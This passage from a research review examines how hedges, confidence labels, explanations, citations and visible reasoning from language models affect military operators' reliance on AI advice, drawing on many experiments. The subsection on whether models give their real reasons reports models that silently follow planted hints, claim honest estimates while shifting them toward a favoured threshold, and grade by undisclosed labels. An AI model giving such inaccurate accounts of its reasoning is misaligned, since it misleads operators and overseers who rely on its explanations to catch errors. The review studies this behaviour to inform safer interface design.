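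In the unrest example, 90% falls under "very likely". But the range of 70% to 97% runs from "likely" to "almost certain", so no single term covers it. An analyst following the directive could write that unrest is very likely and then in a separate sentence that confidence is low because there are only 20 comparable cases.

Language models add another number that is easy to confuse with these. Suppose a model writes "an attack is likely" and the display adds "confidence: 85%". An officer could take this to mean an 85% chance of attack. But the figure may be the model's estimate that its answer is correct, perhaps meaning an 85% chance that "likely" is the right conclusion to draw from the reports. The label should make clear what the number refers to.

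A scale works only if readers apply it, and many don't. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes a test in which 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports assigned a percentage to each of several sentences that differed only in the probability phrase. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but disagreed widely about the other phrases.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (*Verbal probabilities*, 2019) tested ways of presenting the directive's scale to 924 people online. With no guidance, readers' interpretations matched the scale 32% of the time on average. Putting the range in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised this to 66%. Showing the range only when readers hovered over the phrase or clicked through to a table made no substantial difference. Any system that produces written assessments could easily print the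 range, though about a third of interpretations still didn't match the scale when the range was beside the phrase.

### Do language models use these words as people do?

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined studies in which people had assigned numbers to 115 expressions of probability, with an average of 336 ratings for each. They then told language models to use these expressions when answering questions, and checked whether the human values predicted which answers were right. With GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, the values predicted this better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school-level maths problems, where the values did worse than chance, so a reader who relied on its wording to decide which answers to check would have been misled.

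The models often used words such as "possible" when they were much more certain than a person using them would be. Duan and colleagues therefore built a separate dictionary for each model, which assigns a number to each phrase. Their method adjusts these numbers until they best predict which of the model's answers are right. Because some phrases are rare, it also moves the numbers for phrases with similar meanings closer together. The resulting scores predicted errors better than other methods that use a single answer, and about as well as methods that need the model to answer the same question many times.

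Software could use such a dictionary to replace a model's word with the standard term that fits that word's record of accuracy, so "possibly" might appear on screen as "likely (55–80%)". The dictionary may stop working when the subject changes, because the confidence behind a model's phrases can shift, as Liu and Cohan found with GPT-5. An armed force would need to build and test a dictionary for each kind of task, and repeat the work whenever it changed the model.

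Allied forces also read in different languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) compared five languages and found that readers were more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. A hedge that prompts officers in one country to check an answer may seem like ordinary politeness to officers in another.

### When does a hedge help?

A hedge is a phrase that signals doubt without putting a number on it. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), the best-known experiment on hedges in generated text, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right half the time. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's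 not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Participants could open the linked sources or search the internet.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the correct answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
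| Willingness to use the system (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the system and raised their accuracy, compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in their willingness to use the system, so this is weak evidence that first-person wording works better. Both groups were less accurate than people who had no AI.

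Hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others, so the hedges probably helped by making people check. When the system hedged in the first person, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the questions with hedged answers and 23% of those without. When it used impersonal hedges, they spent 2.23 minutes per question if the answer was hedged and 1.84 if it was not.

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" also seem to have made people more careful with the whole system, including its unhedged answers. When the system was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% for both the impersonal group and people who never saw a hedge. Participants' explanations fit this. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to the system's limits, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who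 more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. An operator who reads "it's unclear" may conclude that nobody could know the answer and stop looking for it.

Random hedges could help in this experiment because the system was so often wrong. When it was wrong, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, from 43.6% to 52.0%. When it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy by 3.0 points. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, random first-person hedges do more good than harm only if the system's accuracy is below 8.4/(8.4 + 3.0), or about 74%. Impersonal hedges produced a gain of 15.2 points and a loss of 11.7, which puts their threshold at about 57%. These thresholds are rough, since they come from an exploratory analysis, but most systems worth deploying should be well above them and would therefore need hedges that appear mainly on their wrong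 answers.

For *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI model, GPT-4.1, which piece to place but can't see what it does. The 210 participants took that person's position, read the AI's message after a move and decided whether to accept the move. The AI had picked the right piece in only 36% of the moves they judged.

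| What participants saw | Accepted right pieces | Accepted wrong pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message with an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges only on wrong pieces | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges where the AI's own estimates showed most doubt | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

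Hedges that researchers placed only on wrong moves worked almost as well as letting people see the board. No real system could do this, because it would have to know which of its moves were wrong. When hedges were placed based on the AI's own uncertainty, people were no better at telling right moves from wrong ones than with the description alone, and possibly worse. That uncertainty was a very poor guide to errors, since 69% of the moves the AI flagged were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. Acceptance of correct moves fell from 87% to 49% when they were hedged.

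This appears to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that random hedges helped. The most likely explanation is that the medical participants could look things up, while the puzzle participants could not see the piece. If so, a hedge on a targeting display would be more useful to an analyst who can call up another image than to a gun crew that has only the message.

The finding on plain descriptions is the more practical one. The plain description expressed no doubt, yet it reduced acceptance of wrong pieces by 21 percentage points and barely reduced acceptance of right ones. The AI's original messages often just repeated the person's vague instruction. When the message stated exactly which piece the AI had placed, people could compare it with the one they had meant. For a drone operator, a vague message would be "tracking the truck." A message such as "tracking the second truck from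 the front, with the canvas cover" would let the operator notice if the system had picked the wrong one.

Similar objects caused another problem, which matters for convoys and decoys. When the researchers added pieces that looked like the intended one, the share of wrong placements rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' reported uncertainty barely changed. The models tended to settle on one of the look-alikes rather than spread their estimates across them. They also rarely expressed doubt without being asked. GPT-5.5, the newest of the three, asked for clarification on about 6% of instructions when it worked from images, and all three models hedged in fewer than 1% of their replies.

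How well a model's hedges match its errors depends heavily on the task. In these puzzles, the models' uncertainty separated right moves from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.66. Meyer and colleagues found an AUC of 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 on trivia. A system whose hedges are useful when it looks up a missile's range could therefore give useless ones when it picks a vehicle out of a column.

### Labels and scores on generated text

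A display can attach a confidence label or score to an answer without changing the answer's wording. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm a wrong label does. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles alone. They then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answers. The advice was right on 10 puzzles. The label matched the advice on 8 puzzles (high when right, low when wrong), was reversed on 7, and was medium on 5.

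Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence label was fitting and by 2 points when the label was misleading. Overstated confidence led people to abandon correct answers for wrong ones, while understated confidence led them to ignore good advice. Among people who started with a wrong answer and got correct advice, those who saw a low-confidence label rejected the advice much more often than they took it. Those who saw a high-confidence label took it more often than they rejected it.

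Overly cautious labels can do harm. A contractor worried about liability might mark every output "low confidence", and operators would then discard good warnings along with bad ones.

The 20-point gain is close to the most that labels could achieve. In this experiment, the fitting labels correctly distinguished every right answer from every wrong one, which no real system can do. Even if a system is perfectly calibrated and marks answers "high" when they are 90% likely to be right, one in ten of those answers will be wrong. Every participant also saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles.

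Participants rated advice with a high label as more useful than advice with a low one (2.48 versus 1.87 out of 4). Ratings differed much less between fitting and misleading labels (2.21 versus 2.09). Tuning an assistant to user ratings would therefore probably favour high labels over accurate ones.

Some sentences in a long answer may be right and others wrong, so a single label for the whole answer loses information. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed uncertainty information helps. They had 192 Americans, nearly all with university degrees, answer eight medical questions of the kind that Kim and colleagues used, again with an AI that was right on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and the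 arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw the model's less certain words shaded red.

| | No scores | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Opened a linked source | 55.7% | No significant change | 31.8% | No significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No significant change | 24.7% | No significant change |
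| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Gave the correct answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more. Scores for each step made them less sure of their own answers but also less likely to check them. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the scores as a form of checking. That would be dangerous, because the model had produced these scores and nobody had calibrated them.

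Readers have good reason to distrust word-level shading, because it shows how likely the model was to choose a word, which is different from how likely the claim is to be true. If the model gave "lorry" and "truck" similar probabilities, a correct sentence may get a red mark, while a false unit number with a high probability stays unmarked. Readers may then take the unmarked text as verified. The experiment can't show whether this explains the rise in agreement, and the three displays also differed in their graphics and in how the researchers obtained the scores.

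A display that scores each step in a course of action should also show the chance that the whole plan will succeed. If a plan has five independent steps that must all work, and each has a 90% chance of success, the plan has a 59% chance (0.9⁵). An officer who sees five scores of 90% could easily think the plan is safer than that.

### Success, failure and plain language

Wording can also change how attractive an action seems even when the probability stays the same. *Shaping Choices* (2025), presented to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, tested this with 274 American undergraduates. Each read about a military operation that could kill civilians, either a strike on a militant leader in a crowded city or the clearing of explosives from a village. The text gave either a 50% chance of success or a 50% chance of failure. Some students read only a version full of military jargon, while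 the others also read an AI-simplified version.

Students rated military action as more desirable when the text mentioned success (6.43) than when it mentioned failure (5.88). Simplified language had a slightly larger effect, with ratings of 6.48 compared with 5.74 for jargon. Both effects were small, accounting for about 2% and 5% of the variation in ratings, respectively. Neither change affected whether students said they would take the action, and simplified language didn't improve their scores on a comprehension test. Only the simplified-language group read the scenario twice, which could also have affected their results.

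Framing can change the choices that soldiers in training make. In *Words Matter*, Konheim-Kalkstein and Matthew (2025) asked 173 West Point cadets to choose between a certain outcome and a risky one. The cadets chose the risk more often when the scenario described losses than when it described gains. It made no difference whether the scenario was about the mission or about people. This result is compatible with the study of students because the two studies used different kinds of framing. The students judged a single operation described by its success or failure rate, while the cadets chose between a gamble and a sure thing.

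A language model that drafts several courses of action can introduce this bias without anyone intending it. If it writes that one plan "succeeds in 6 of 10 simulations" and that another "fails in 4 of 10", the plans have the same success rate, but the first will probably look better. A fixed template that gives both numbers for every plan would remove the difference. Simplified text is harder to standardise because a staff officer may not be able to follow a technical report without it. A link to the original would let the officer check the simplified version, but few people may open it.

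### Writing one sentence

For the unrest example, the evidence favours a sentence like this: "Unrest followed within four weeks in 18 of 20 past cases with these signs, but none of those governments could shut down mobile internet." Nobody has tested that sentence on operators. It gives a count because "18 of 20" conveys both the rate and how little evidence there is, which would otherwise take separate sentences under Directive 203. It uses the word "unrest" because that is what the records contain. It also states the main reason the past cases might not apply, which gives operators something to investigate, unlike "moderate confidence".

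If the screen has room for both a standard term and the percentage range, the range should appear next to the term, not behind a hover or a click. A radar console may have room for only a word or a symbol, in which case crews would have to learn the sample size and the comparison cases in training.

Much of what a language model writes can't be compared with a set of past cases. In a supply plan, "I'm not sure this route will work" is a weak warning because it gives the officer nothing specific to check. A better warning is "This route assumes the bridge can carry 60 tonnes, and the only source is a survey from 2019." In the puzzle experiment, an exact description like this exposed errors even without a hedge. Hedges probably helped in the medical experiment because they led people to check, and the more specific warning also gives the officer a particular claim to check.

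A system should use a general hedge only where tests on the same task show that it marks the less reliable answers. Steyvers and colleagues' simulation suggests that wording tied to a model's internal confidence can help when that confidence is informative. A developer can check this by comparing the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers. If 40% of hedged answers are wrong and only 5% of the rest, operators can use the hedge to decide which answers to check. If the figures are 12% and 10%, the hedge will lead operators to discount good advice and help them catch few errors, so the developer should remove it.

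## Do explanations, citations and visible reasoning help operators catch errors?

A hedge tells an operator that an answer may be wrong, but a reason can also show where the mistake is. If a system labels a vehicle a missile launcher and gives the long tube on its back as the reason, an analyst can check the image and see that the tube is a drainpipe. Designers add explanations, source links and displays of a model's reasoning in the hope that operators will catch errors this way.

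An explanation can fail to help an analyst catch errors in two ways. The analyst may have no time or means to check the stated reason, and may believe the label more just because a reason came with it. The stated reason may also not be what produced the label. For example, the system may cite a tube on a truck as its reason for the label "launcher" when it chose that label because the truck was parked at a known launch site, and would have done so without the tube.

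### Explanations make people accept more advice, right or wrong

Even before language models existed, explanations could make people trust automation too much. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Learning why the aid might err made them trust it and rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted. The same explanation could therefore overcome algorithm aversion when an aid is reliable but cause over-reliance when it isn't.

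Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations of an AI's individual answers in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

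For language models, the most useful experiment is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), by several of the researchers who ran the medical study of hedges. In it, 308 Americans answered eight factual questions with a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The assistant's answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The last row of the table averages people's accuracy over right and wrong advice.

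| | Answer alone | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the assistant was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when the assistant was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Gave the correct answer overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

In one study, explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. People who saw only the answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

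Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. So a contradiction in an explanation can expose an error, but people still usually accepted the wrong answer.

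### Do models give their real reasons?

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into questions for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was A. The models shifted towards the answer the cue favoured and wrote step-by-step explanations that justified it without mentioning the cue.

Tests in 2025 found that newer models often gave incomplete reasons for their answers, even though they had been trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young then ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models, with hints such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. The models acknowledged the hint between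 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size.

An operator who sees only a model's final answer can miss influences that appear in its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The method is crude because it searches for words such as "expert" or "source", which can occur for other reasons. But some of the differences are too large for that to explain. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed hints in 819 cases and never used any of the words in its answer.

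Newer models often ignore planted hints, so these tests reveal less about them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that still affect these models. In one test, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet that sends money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. The researchers set the threshold at the model's usual median estimate, so if the model ignored the bet, its estimates would fall on the good side half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the good side about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time.

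Gemini often admitted in its reasoning that it had taken the bet into account. The Claude models often stated that their estimate was honest while adjusting it until it passed the threshold. (The researchers developed the tests mainly on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking.)

Another of their tests is closer to staff work than the bet, which is artificial. Coding agents graded texts that were all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher grades to texts labelled as the work of more capable models, and mostly gave no sign that the labels had influenced them. A system that grades intelligence reports might similarly favour those from a well-regarded unit while giving reasons based only on their content.

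*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. An account can leave out one influence and still be accurate about the others. Training may make explanations more faithful. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), it raised the correlation between how much influence models said a factor had and how much it actually had from near zero to about 0.66.

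A justification can help an operator check a single answer even if it played no part in producing that answer. If the system cites a launch tube and the image really shows one, the vehicle is probably a launcher, whatever the system was responding to. But to judge how the system will do on the next image, the operator needs to know what it was actually responding to, because a system that recognizes launchers by the launch sites around them may miss one in a forest.

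Testers can check a claimed cause by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to everyday model errors. The model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, and the researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 attempts. A military tester could similarly remove a unit's name from a report and see whether the grade changes, but an operator on shift will rarely have time to do this.

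### Showing people the model's reasoning

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Seeing a model compare possibilities and correct itself might help people notice where its answer is uncertain, or it might just impress them.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested what happens when a person knows something the AI doesn't. Their 752 participants predicted which job candidates an employer would hire. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI saw scores for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a personality score, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI lacked this score. Participants made their own choice first, then saw the AI's advice and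 could change their minds.

Some participants saw the AI's reasoning, while others saw only the words "AI is thinking". On the second set of candidates, participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw a longer version. The personality score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with the longer version.

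The loss is only two or three points, but officers in a headquarters often know something the system doesn't. An officer who has just spoken to a patrol, for example, could give what she learned too little weight after seeing the system's reasoning. Making up their minds before seeing the advice didn't fully protect participants.

People who can't check an answer at all may still benefit from seeing the reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates difficult science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Each group had 25 people, who each judged eight answers.

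| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues found that showing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This result doesn't support their conclusion that reasoning persuades people without informing them. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, because that argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Presenting both sides gave the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but with only about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

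User ratings were again a poor measure of whether an explanation helped people catch errors. Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning 56.5% of the time, even though the one-sided argument led them to accept the largest number of wrong answers.

Readers notice some flaws in reasoning much more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one model's explanation of a moral judgement about a pictured situation and said whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers left some explanations intact and altered others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

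| Flaw in the explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Since 15.5% of readers reported an error where there was none, the true detection rate for missing steps may be closer to one in four. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in reasoning that models produced without interference. A confident tone cut readers' odds of reporting an error by about 40% but didn't change how much they said they trusted the system.

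These readers were explicitly asked about errors, but officers reading a routine summary would not be. In an intelligence summary, the equivalent of a missing step is an omitted contrary report. Nothing on the screen would look wrong, so an officer would have to know that the report exists or think to ask for it.

### Citations and links

A citation should help readers catch errors because it leads to material that the model didn't write, but it also increases their trust before they open it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. References made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them. Invented or broken references had the same effect as valid ones.

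In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested a live chatbot whose answers had zero, one or five citations. Citations raised people's trust in the answers, even when the citations were random. Trust was lower when people checked the citations, though people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

Both experiments asked people about their trust, whereas Kim and colleagues measured reliance and found that sources helped. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues used sources that were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Still, 189 of their 308 participants never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, most people who opened a source still answered incorrectly, though they did better than those who had sources and didn't open them (37.0% correct, compared with 24.2%).

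Adding an explanation to the sources can be worthwhile even if it leads people to accept more wrong answers, provided the system is right often enough. In that experiment, adding one raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the assistant was wrong. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the explanation is worth adding when the system is right more than 8.7/(8.7 + 6.5), or 57%, of the time. If accepting a wrong answer is four times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the threshold rises to 84%. These figures are only a rough guide, because people might react differently to a more accurate assistant.

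Linking each claim to its evidence should make checking easier than listing sources at the end. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested such an interface for questions about academic papers. Its 26 participants trusted the language model less than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it didn't change significantly. They were short of time and several made few edits to the model's text, both of which are also likely in a command post. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

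### Headings, lists and bold text

There is much less evidence on layout. ChatGPT's answers in Kim and colleagues' study varied widely in their use of paragraphs and lists, so the researchers had it write a single paragraph each time. That made the comparison of explanations and sources cleaner, but the study didn't test whether a numbered list would have been more persuasive.

The best-known figures on formatting measure which answers people prefer, not how much they rely on them. *Does Style Matter?* (2024), by Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Longer answers had a clear advantage, while lists, headings and bold text had much smaller effects.

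Layout could make errors easier or harder to catch. A numbered list of the steps in a supply plan might make a missing step easier to see, or it might make an incomplete plan look finished. An experiment could test this by giving officers a plan with the same wording as a paragraph or a list, leaving a step out of some versions, and counting how many officers notice.

### Looking supported and being easy to test

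The results make more sense if designers distinguish material that makes an answer look supported from material that lets the operator test it quickly. Designers can tell the two apart by asking what the operator would see if the answer were wrong, and how soon. Valid and invented references look the same until someone opens them, so they raise trust equally. But anyone who compared the figures for Brazil's population could see that the answer was wrong.

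In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people find the exit of a maze with an AI's help. If the maze was hard, people accepted wrong advice less often when the AI's proposed route was drawn on it, because following a line is much quicker than solving the maze. Explanations that took more effort to check worked less well.

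A testable explanation isn't always enough to help people catch errors. Participants in the hiring experiment knew exactly what the AI was missing, but seeing its reasoning still drew them towards its advice.

Military text written by AI can easily look better supported than it is. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), people rated 240 model outputs from scenarios such as whether to engage or withdraw from an enemy ship. Average ratings were between 3.4 and 4.2 out of 5 for plausibility and for offering clear actions, but only 2.43 for showing assumptions, sources or reasoning. The raters often disagreed, and nobody had to act on the outputs.

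An invented intelligence summary shows what the distinction means in practice. The first version looks well supported:

> **Assessment:** An enemy air defence battery has moved to the quarry at Velin.
>
> **Basis:** Satellite imagery, signals reporting and several local accounts support this assessment. The move fits the enemy's practice of hiding launchers at industrial sites.
>
> **Sources:** 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

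The second uses the same five sources:

> An enemy air defence battery may have moved to the quarry at Velin. A satellite image from 08:40 on Tuesday shows four long trucks there (attached, with a picture of a known launcher at the same scale for comparison). Radio traffic nearby has increased, but the sender is unknown. Three local accounts mention missiles, but all three repeat one post from 07:10. The latest image of the battery's old site is from Saturday, before the supposed move.

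If the trucks were carrying gravel, the first version would read the same, and an officer would have to open the sources to find the mistake. At two minutes per source, that takes 10 minutes for one summary and 10 hours for the 60 that might arrive in a shift. With the second version, she can compare the two pictures in perhaps 10 seconds, or 10 minutes for all 60 summaries.

The second version also shows that the local accounts are not independent. Suppose the battery is as likely to be there as not before any accounts arrive, and an account of missiles is three times as likely if the battery is there as if it isn't. Three independent accounts would raise the chance that it is there to 96% (odds of 27 to 1), but three copies of one post would raise it only to 75% (odds of 3 to 1). An operator can't tell which case applies from the list of source numbers in the first version.

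The last sentence identifies what is missing, which readers are unlikely to notice themselves. It also gives the officer a decisive check, because a new image showing the battery still at the old site would prove the summary wrong.

Neither summary shows how the model reached its conclusion. If a colonel's guess in the instructions swayed the model, both summaries could leave that out. The officer can still find out whether the trucks are launchers.

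Nobody has tested these two versions on officers. In the second, if the model writes the details itself, it can invent a time or attach the wrong picture, and the precision would make a false summary more convincing. Software could instead take the times, pictures and links directly from the database, leaving the model to write only the sentences around them.

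## Do military personnel trust AI advice too much or too little?

Most of the experiments on hedges, explanations and chat interfaces tested civilians. A few newer studies tested cadets, officers and other military personnel, and their results seem to conflict. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians did. Israeli personnel preferred human intelligence officers to software, Australian cadets took little notice of AI labels, and senior US officers reported fairly high trust in AI. Armed forces want to buy systems that are nearly always right, which are also the most likely to make users careless, but none of these studies used such a system.

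### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues made the most direct comparison. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, out of 529 invited. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

Participants had to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some features hidden. They answered first. In most rounds, an adviser, either an AI or a human analyst, then gave its own identification, and participants could change their answer. They read one sentence saying either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes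 under these conditions" or that it was still in testing and training. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. They report the rate of switching to the AI's wrong answer as 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians in one place, and as 8.3% and 18.2% in another, because the two pairs of figures are shares of different totals.

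The lower figures are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, 20 out of 516 for cadets and 143 out of 1,592 for civilians. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so about 524 of those rounds would have had AI advice. The 516 must therefore include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The higher figures come from a regression of only the trials with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. They better measure how people respond to a wrong recommendation.

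Even the higher figures include people who couldn't switch to the AI's wrong answer because they had already given it themselves. A rough estimate can exclude them by assuming that half of the advice was wrong and that first answers were as accurate as during practice (77% for cadets, 52% for civilians).

| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of times | 20 | 143 |
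| Share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong AI advice (regression) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Share of trials where wrong AI advice contradicted a right first answer (estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

Cadets did better on every measure, but perhaps not because of how they regard AI. With only two possible answers, a practice score of 52% is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The regression still finds a gap after adjusting for practice scores, but the adjustment may not remove the influence of skill, because skill could have two opposite effects that cancel out. Skilled people's first answers are right more often, which gives a wrong adviser more chances to mislead them, but they should also be harder to persuade.

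The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians did the task three years earlier, most were not American, and 43% were men, compared with 72% of the cadets. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the result but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

General trust in AI doesn't explain why cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians. Cadets scored slightly higher on a seven-question trust index (0.61 compared with 0.59 out of 1). The groups did differ on one question, whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans. More civilians agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 percentage points, while more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 points.

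### Were the cadets also averse to good advice?

The same paper reports algorithm aversion in 44.4% of cadets' trials and 45.1% of civilians', and concludes that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. But these figures seem to include every trial in which the advice was correct and the participant didn't switch answers. A cadet who answered "enemy" and kept that answer after the AI correctly said "enemy" would count as averse despite agreeing with the AI.

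Arithmetic supports this reading. The AI should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the paper counts 229 cases of aversion. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong in at least 89% of those 258 trials, but they were wrong only 23% of the time.

If cadets were as accurate in their first answers as they were during practice, about 59 of their 258 first answers were wrong. They switched to the right answer in about 29 of these cases and rejected good advice in the other 30, or about half. The share of good advice rejected depends heavily on the assumed accuracy, rising to 62% if 70% of first answers were right and falling to 25% if 85% were. The same method implies that civilians followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, an odd result that suggests practice scores are a poor guide to first answers.

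Kahn and colleagues could settle this with their own data by counting only the trials where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. Until someone does, the paper is reasonable evidence that cadets resist wrong advice better than civilians do, but not that the two groups are equally averse to correct advice.

People show good judgement when they switch answers more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong. Resisting wrong advice isn't enough, because a cadet who never changed an answer would have no automation bias. The rough estimates suggest that cadets switched in about half of the cases where the AI's advice would correct a mistake and a tenth of those where it would introduce one.

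### Calibration or trust in a label?

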